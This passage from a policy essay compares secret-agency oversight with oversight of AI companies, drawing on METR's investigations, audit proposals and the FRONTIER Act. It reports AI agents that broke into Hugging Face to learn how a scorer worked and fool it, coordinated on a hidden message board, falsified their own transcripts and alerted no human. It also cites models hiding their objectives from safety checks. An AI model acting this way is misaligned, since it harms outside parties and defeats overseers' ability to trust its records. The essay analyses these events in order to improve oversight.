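- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

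OpenAI asked METR to add the question about the test.

The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI also gave them a copy of an improvised message board where agents had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read it.

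METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that METR could not, for example, rerun the test with different instructions to see whether the agents would still attack.

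### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI had no duty to tell METR anything. METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset and rely on the company to assemble it.

OpenAI also decided much of what was relevant. It chose 26 June as the start because, it said, a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates suit a study of the attack, but they leave out much of what an outsider would want to know about OpenAI.

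OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May. One of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. METR's agreement excluded these events, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

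Even within the agreed dates, OpenAI at first supplied only part of the evidence. It provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could find the agents behind only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face.

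The investigators described this weakness in the draft they sent OpenAI on 7 August. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity on the board, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set. METR estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity.

Other overseers could use the same test if they have one complete record, like the message board, to measure how much is missing from a selection of files. The DNFSB's staff had no such record to compare with the blacked-out reports from Nevada.

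OpenAI controlled clearance by deciding whom to invite. If it had refused a request, METR could not have gone to a court or asked a legislature to cut OpenAI's budget. METR's only sanction was to publish a description of what it had not seen. On 3 August METR asked for broader datasets, but offered to proceed without them if its report could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect the data, but supplied most of what METR wanted less than two weeks later.

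The prospect of an embarrassing paragraph therefore seems to have worked on OpenAI, perhaps because the company needed a credible report while the public was paying attention. It would probably work less well on a company whose incident was not publicly known.

METR was much freer than most cleared overseers to tell others what it had found. Ron Wyden could only hint at what he knew about phone records, while METR published a 91-page report. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

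The redactions it noted covered some details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also let METR publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers still learned roughly what the agents had written.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics objected to calling the investigation independent because OpenAI had set the dates, could delete material and would decide whether to invite METR next time. METR conceded that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction had been affected by its awareness that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its conclusions.

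The investigators could fairly reply that OpenAI had widened their access twice when they said the evidence was incomplete. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an "excellent precedent". The extra visits also changed METR's findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it found was a small experiment.

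The report included findings that were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. It also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and not, as commonly believed, to steal the test's answers. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

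METR also filled a gap in OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR at least described them. OpenAI told the agents to exploit each program only through one specified flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used another method.

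The critics are right about the scope of the investigation but too harsh on its findings. METR reached conclusions that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, and was open about what it could not examine. But the investigation excluded the subjects on which OpenAI had the most to lose, such as why its staff had not stopped the agents sooner. On that question, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, which METR did not see before publication.

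### The Frontier Risk Report

A few months earlier, METR had tried a broader arrangement that did not depend on anything having gone wrong. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving.

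METR used this to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, under which METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

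The companies still had two protections. Before approving the use of its information, any company could have left the project without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. Each company could also redact or anonymise its non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

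METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a published ranking would have given companies that lagged behind their rivals on safety a strong reason to catch up.

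METR said it made these choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies. A reader commenting on its summary pointed out that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

The report covered topics that OpenAI later excluded from the August investigation, including how companies monitored their agents. But METR learned much of this from what the companies told it, whereas in August it could read the agents' own records. An overseer would ideally have both kinds of access.

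### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its owner gives them access.

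*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's publications, and can demand redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

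These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, because investigators who work among the staff can find things they would not have known to request. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority to be there, whereas METR's researchers are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

The agreed limits on redaction did not cover everything METR wrote about Anthropic. The company could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings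 depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but could not judge it. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted report or the missing information. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's worry about its rivals is real, and publishing research methods could speed up the race that METR was measuring. But that worry is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence in confidence to a few members of an elected committee than for refusing to publish it.

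### What the law requires

In the United States, even the federal government's testers have mostly relied on companies' consent. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, May 2026) said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the government, worked through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not give an auditor a right of access.

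The European Commission has the strongest legal right to look inside an AI company. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

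However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to examine the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission would have a better case for examining GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for about 5% of the agents.

American state laws mostly require AI companies to inform officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Act protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but does not let officials inspect a company's systems or files.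 From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

American agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can also use their general powers to investigate companies. The FTC can demand documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices, and can ask a court to enforce the demand, which METR cannot do. But such demands are better suited to investigating suspected breaches of the law than to routine safety oversight.

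The table compares METR's position at OpenAI with the legal position of the DNFSB and a typical American inspector general.

| Question | METR at OpenAI | DNFSB | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the overseer be told, or must it ask? | It had to ask, once OpenAI had invited it in | It mostly asks, but can require regular reports and station inspectors at sites | She asks, with a right to all the agency's records; staff can also bring her complaints |
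| Who decides what is relevant? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The Board, though the Energy Department now disputes how far this goes | The inspector general, but some agency heads can block an inquiry on national security grounds |
| Who grants clearance? | OpenAI decided whom to admit | The Energy Department | Often the agency or the President |
| What follows a refusal? | METR could only publish what was missing | The Board reports it to Congress; its subpoena power is in doubt while it has one member | She reports it to the agency's head, and can tell Congress; she cannot subpoena the agency |
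| Whom may the overseer tell? | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The Energy Secretary, Congress and the public, but it cannot publish classified information | The agency's head and Congress, and the public if the findings are not classified |

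## Where a private AI company differs from a secret government agency

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that AI companies are similar enough to secret agencies for cleared oversight to work for them too. Most of the legal differences make a company easier to oversee than an agency, but the technology makes oversight harder.

### Secrets protected by contract

An NSA employee who leaks a classified document can go to prison under the Espionage Act. An AI company cannot classify anything, because American classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It protects its research with nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law instead. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, but a company may show its own secrets to anyone it likes.

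The obstacle that stopped the ethics inquiry into the surveillance programme in 2006 doesn't arise here, because no President has to approve METR's staff before they read OpenAI's transcripts. If a legislature gave inspectors a right to enter AI companies, judges would have little reason to let a company choose its own inspectors, since their deference in *Egan* concerned the government's duty to protect national security. A company could still fairly ask for background checks, because a foreign state might try to recruit an inspector with access to model weights.

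The good record on leaks is a weaker precedent for AI companies. Congressional staff and inspectors general knew that a leak could put them in prison, whereas an outside evaluator who leaks mostly risks a lawsuit. The evaluator may also go on to work for a rival company. Federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, and Congress could reduce the difference in penalties by passing a law that applies the same rule to outside evaluators.

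### Owners instead of voters

Congress helped the Justice Department's inspector general by attaching conditions to the department's budget. It can't do this to a company that raises its money from investors. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced the new shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, or about $79 billion in total.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power over the company. The company must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the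 trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

The trustees are the closest thing Anthropic has to a congressional committee, because they don't work for its managers and can replace most of the directors. But the public didn't elect them, and the power to choose directors does not alone entitle them to read files or question researchers. They would need guaranteed access like an inspector general's to check what the directors tell them.

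A company that sells shares to the public has a duty to inform investors, who can sue if it misleads them about its risks, whereas a President faced no penalty for failing to tell Congress about a covert action on time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic spent about 94 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, a company can warn investors about a danger in general terms without showing them the evidence.

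### Privilege and rights

A company cannot claim executive privilege, which officials have cited to keep drafts from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It can claim attorney-client privilege, which protects its communications with its lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a test failed, the conversation may be privileged, but an investigator can still ask the engineer whether the test failed. Draft safety assessments should therefore be easier to get from a company than from an agency, unless the company has its lawyers run the assessment.

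The Fourth Amendment protects a private company from unreasonable searches, a right that a government agency lacks. Congress could give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to nuclear weapons sites because the government owns them. A law that copied those words for AI companies would probably be challenged in court. Inspectors would need the company's consent, a warrant, or a law that set clear limits on their visits.

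### Commercial rivalry

Officials have usually hidden programmes from Congress because they feared leaks or objections. A company also has to worry about competitors, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting so much of what METR wrote about the company's research. An inspector general works for one agency, but METR works with several rival companies, and each has to trust METR's staff not to pass its ideas to the others.

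AI companies also risk falling behind their rivals if they delay. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. He also concluded that it would host outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would adopt the other measures in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. Naval Reactors has never had to worry that repeating a safety test would let a competitor launch a submarine first, so its record is a poor argument for letting AI companies regulate themselves.

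Competition can also help overseers. Business customers may prefer a model that outsiders have examined, so a company can gain from inviting them in. The CIA has no customers to lose to a more open rival. But a company has this incentive only when customers care about safety and can tell a thorough examination from a superficial one.

### Staff who can leave

Former intelligence officers remain bound by secrecy agreements for life. Researchers who leave an AI company can usually criticise it in general terms immediately, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did after leaving OpenAI. They cannot publish its code or training methods, but federal law protects them if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. They don't need instructions from the head of the company to do so, unlike the whistleblower who had to wait for instructions from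 Tulsi Gabbard.

That protection is limited because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. A company can also use money to keep people quiet. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which former employees could have lost their equity for criticising the company.

Information tenting reduces how much each employee knows and can therefore disclose. Automation could also reduce the number of employees who could speak out or resign in protest. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the most advanced systems were trustworthy, partly because AI would let companies do research with fewer humans.

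### The power to compel, and how a government can abuse it

A government can subpoena, fine or shut down a company much more easily than it can one of its own agencies. When Congress holds an official in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, it normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department answers to the same President as the official. A company has no such protection, so the DNFSB's failure to get answers from the Energy Department is a poor guide to how a regulator would fare against an AI company, provided the regulator could impose real penalties and was willing to do so.

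The government can use the same powers to punish a company for resisting it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

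The Pentagon made two designations under separate laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one was retaliation and violated Anthropic's right to free speech, as Nolan recounts. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

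Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Former officials supported the request, including Leon Panetta, who had revealed the CIA's hidden programme to Congress in 2009 (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

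The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on a supplier that objects to some lawful uses of its product, but it could have ended the contract and bought AI elsewhere. It went further by restricting what other contractors may use, and the San Francisco judge's finding of retaliation makes the security explanation harder to accept.

Anthropic got into this dispute by trying to limit how a government could use its models, which many people would consider a safety measure, and not by refusing inspection. An AI company in that position has good reason to fear that government inspectors would pass what they learned to officials who wanted to punish it. The power to inspect AI companies should therefore belong to a body that neither buys their products nor takes orders from a department that does. Requiring notice and reasons before a penalty is imposed, and prompt review by a court,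 would also help.

### Capabilities that change within months

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

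The British Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) published its report on Russia nine months after finishing it. If AI models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow almost fivefold in nine months, so a similar delay could leave an AI report describing models that nobody uses any more.

Progress in ordinary work may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on METR's trend, but annual reports could still go out of date quickly, because even time horizons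 that doubled only every seven months would more than triple in a year.

The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from about 1.3 to three times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) treats this as a reason to shorten its forecasts. It now forecasts that AI will probably become able to replace a team of the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. If this forecast is right, a company could stop needing its human researchers in the course of an overseer's annual review.

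Congressional committees are badly prepared to oversee AI projects. They usually check programmes against fixed requirements, costs and deadlines, according to a Just Security article on AI in American intelligence agencies. That works for a satellite, but an AI project's goals may change halfway through. The article proposed closed briefings twice a year, committee staff who specialise in particular technologies, and informal conversations with project leaders.

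Specialist staff would be a clear improvement, but briefings every six months would leave long gaps. The article also compared the committees to a company's board, which need not see "every scrap of paper" that managers do. That is fine when the managers' summaries are reliable, but Lee Hamilton accepted Robert McFarlane's word about the Contras, and British judges approved warrants based on MI5's false description of how it stored data. Overseers therefore need somebody who reads the original documents.

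It would be better to tie the timing of reports to what the company does. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed requiring reports at regular intervals, whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Companies take these measurements themselves, so inspectors would have to check that they had not missed a point when a report was due.

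With these triggers and full-time inspectors at the companies, a part-time committee could probably keep up, because its members would decide only the few matters that inspectors brought to them and would not have to follow every model. Britain's surveillance judges already work somewhat like this, and they must review an urgent warrant within three working days. A committee that met twice a year and relied on written reports could not do the job.

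### Evidence too large to read, from models that may tamper with it

The Senate intelligence committee voted to study CIA interrogations and published its summary more than five years later, after its staff had gone through six million pages. AI agents can produce a similar volume of records much faster than people can read it, so METR used AI to read OpenAI's transcripts.

Overseers who use AI in this way come to depend on it. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Overseers can reasonably use AI to find every transcript in which an agent interacted with an outside system, but they should be more cautious about letting it decide which of those agents behaved badly. They should also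 read a random sample of transcripts themselves and, where security allows, use a model from another developer, because a company's own model might share the faults they are looking for.

Models may also affect the monitoring. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, "could undermine that work". It added that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

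Secret agencies are only a partial precedent for AI companies. Sailors on the USS *Hampton* faked their reactor's records, and OpenAI's agents later falsified parts of their transcripts. But a sailor at Charleston eventually reported the exam cheating there, while METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human to the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators can also threaten a human witness with prison, but no known threat would reliably make an AI model honest.

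Overseers can rerun an AI model in the same situation, which they can never do with a person. They could run thousands of copies, changing one instruction at a time to see which change alters the model's behaviour. A right to see a company's records should therefore include the right to test the model that produced them. The company should also keep its logs on a system that its AI agents cannot alter.

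### A company doing classified work

If an intelligence agency hires an AI company to adapt a model for analysing intercepted messages and classifies the project, the company takes on most of the disadvantages of a secret agency in addition to its own. Its safety staff, its directors and METR can examine the project only if the government clears them and agrees that they need to know. An employee who resigns and talks about the project risks prison. The company can also tell its overseers that the decision belongs to the agency, while the agency can tell Congress that the details belong to the company.

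The inspector general of an agency covered by the Inspector General Act could subpoena the company's records. But the inspector general would probably focus on whether the agency got what it paid for and used it legally, and might never ask whether the model was safe. The DNFSB's weak rights over contractors suggest that the contract should guarantee access. The contract could name a few safety staff and outside evaluators whom the agency must clear before work starts. It could also let them examine the model without seeing the messages it analyses, so they would need to know fewer of the agency's secrets.

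*Training AGI in Secret* describes a worse version, in which a company's leaders tell the White House about a powerful new AI system but otherwise keep it secret. A President who learned of the system from a whistleblower might shut the project down. If the company had already told him and asked for help with security, he would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The essay compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, though Soviet spies found out anyway.

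This is speculation, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon suggests that companies and governments will not always be such close allies. But the 2001 surveillance programme fits part of the pattern, because the White House kept most of the government's lawyers out of it and private companies helped the NSA.

### A state-run AI project

If the government built the most advanced AI itself, the comparison with secret agencies would be almost exact, but most of the advantages of overseeing a company would disappear. Officials could classify the research and claim executive privilege over drafts. No regulator could realistically fine the project, and staff who left would still be bound to secrecy. Congress would control the project's funding only if it knew what the money was for.

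Hastings-Woodhouse considered this case in detail without recommending such a project. She proposed that Congress create a board of technical experts that would have to approve major decisions, such as training a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Engineers who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue for them. The process would have to settle the dispute as well as record it.

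She also wanted an emergency channel like CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would help if the President did not know about a danger, but it would not help engineers whose President had decided to ignore it.

The board is the most valuable part of her plan and the most vulnerable. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President could probably dismiss its members at will, or leave their seats empty, as Presidents have done at the DNFSB. Empty seats there suit the Energy Department, because the DNFSB can only advise and the department's work continues without it. If the law barred the AI project from training a new model without the board's approval, empty seats would stop the project, and the President would have a strong reason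 to fill them. He could still fill them with loyalists, so the law should also set qualifications for members and require the Senate to confirm them.

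## Rival conclusions for AI companies

Proposals for close inspection of AI companies range from an auditor on the company's payroll to thousands of outside researchers with access to its unreleased models. Each would probably have prevented some of the failures of secret government programmes and missed others.

### An internal auditor who reports to the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues for an audit office like those in banks and listed companies. Its head would report to the board, and its auditors would in principle have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. Many AI companies have signed a European code of practice that requires them to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company manages the gravest risks adequately, and an audit office could take on that responsibility.

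The auditors would check the models themselves, the systems around them (including whether monitoring raises alarms that staff act on), and the decisions people make about them. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for stable controls and more frequent ones after serious incidents. They also suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for sudden problems.

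Critics object that having a company's own employees audit it is "marking one's own homework". Gomez and colleagues reply that outside specialists could join the most important audits, while the most sensitive material stays with the internal team. Auditors who had moved from a safety team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to design. If the company withheld technical evidence, the auditors should tell the board that they could offer only limited assurance.

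Outside reviewers help less if they have to rely on what insiders tell them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the underlying evidence directly.

The government overseer most like an internal auditor is an inspector general. Joel Brenner, the NSA's inspector general, and his office learned of unreported violations at the agency soon after the White House let him into the surveillance programme. An auditor with guaranteed access to every closed project could have started months earlier. But an internal auditor would have been little use against the secret arms sales to Iran, which the President ordered the CIA not to report. An inspector general's reports also go to Congress, whereas a company's board could keep an auditor's findings to itself.

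### Outside auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that oversight by insiders is enough, because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. They want outside experts to audit AI companies, with "deep, secure access" to models, training processes, internal records and staff. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it never releases.

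One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

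British judges approved MI5's warrants for more than a year based on a false description of how it stored data. A second-level audit would have had a fair chance of exposing that, because the auditors would have examined more than the description. They might still have missed a determined attempt to deceive them.

The hardest problem is that a company that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop around, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American listed companies, and say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. Several of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits.

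Their own comparison is with financial auditors. In government, the closest equivalent is the GAO, which had unrestricted access when it reviewed Naval Reactors. But the GAO stopped actively auditing the CIA when the CIA would not cooperate, and AI companies could also refuse to cooperate unless a law or their customers required audits.

### Evaluators who stay inside

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in 2026 that audits should never really end. A few people from an independent organisation would work inside each company, reading its logs and internal chat and talking to its executives. They would have a direct line to the government and would investigate incidents when officials asked.

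He gives several reasons for not sending officials instead. The government lacks the expertise, and its departments are fighting over control of AI policy, so skills built in one could go to waste if another won. Company staff already trust outside evaluators, but would stop talking openly if the NSA joined their chat channel. He also objects on principle to placing officials inside private companies, a practice he associates with the Chinese Communist Party.

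Leicht doubts that Congress will act soon, so he would have the White House simply tell companies that it wants this. He concedes that governing this way is "not precisely constitutional", but expects companies to comply because they do not want to find out what happens if they refuse.

Evaluators who spend time with a company's staff may come to share their views. Leicht replies that this risk is greater now, while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. Rotating evaluators would also help, though he calls the remaining risk an open problem.

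His answer to people who distrust the administration is weaker. He argues that evaluators would only supply information, and that officials would still have to decide separately whether to act on it. But a hostile official would want that information. If evaluators had been in place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government would have had direct contact with people inside the company's offices.

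These evaluators would resemble the DNFSB's resident inspectors. They might have noticed the message board used by OpenAI's agents before the company's leaders did. They could easily lose their access if the government lost interest. Officials in Nevada cut off the DNFSB's access to databases despite a statute, and a White House that arranged the evaluators' access by phone could end it the same way.

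### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could give outside inspectors firmer rights. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, every very large AI developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The rule would apply to companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would work like this:

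1. The company gives the organisation access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It may impose security rules, but only narrow ones.
2. At least every six months, the organisation reports to the company and the department at the same time, and describes any significant limit on what it could see.
3. The company has 30 days to tell the department how it is responding.
4. If the organisation finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company.

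*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill because the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it licenses inspectors, which is more flexible than writing technical standards into law.

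Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The rules on verification require companies to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, which is not the same as logging everything their AI agents do. The bill cleverly encourages independence by revoking an organisation's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. But the bill also protects these organisations from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows, which weakens their incentive to be thorough.

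The bill requires companies to hand over information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment but does not specify who judges what is necessary. The Energy Department exploited the same ambiguity against the DNFSB in 2018, when its order left out the words "the Board considers". Adding "as the organisation considers" to the bill would prevent that dispute.

In other respects the bill improves on the DNFSB's position. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) kept the Board's staff waiting five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory, without penalty. A company that did this could be fined up to $1 million a day. The arrangement is also somewhat like Britain's, where inspectors examine surveillance and judges can stop it. But MI5 normally needs a judge's approval before it starts surveillance, whereas an AI company could carry on until the Secretary intervened,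 so the bill would do little about a Secretary who chose not to act.

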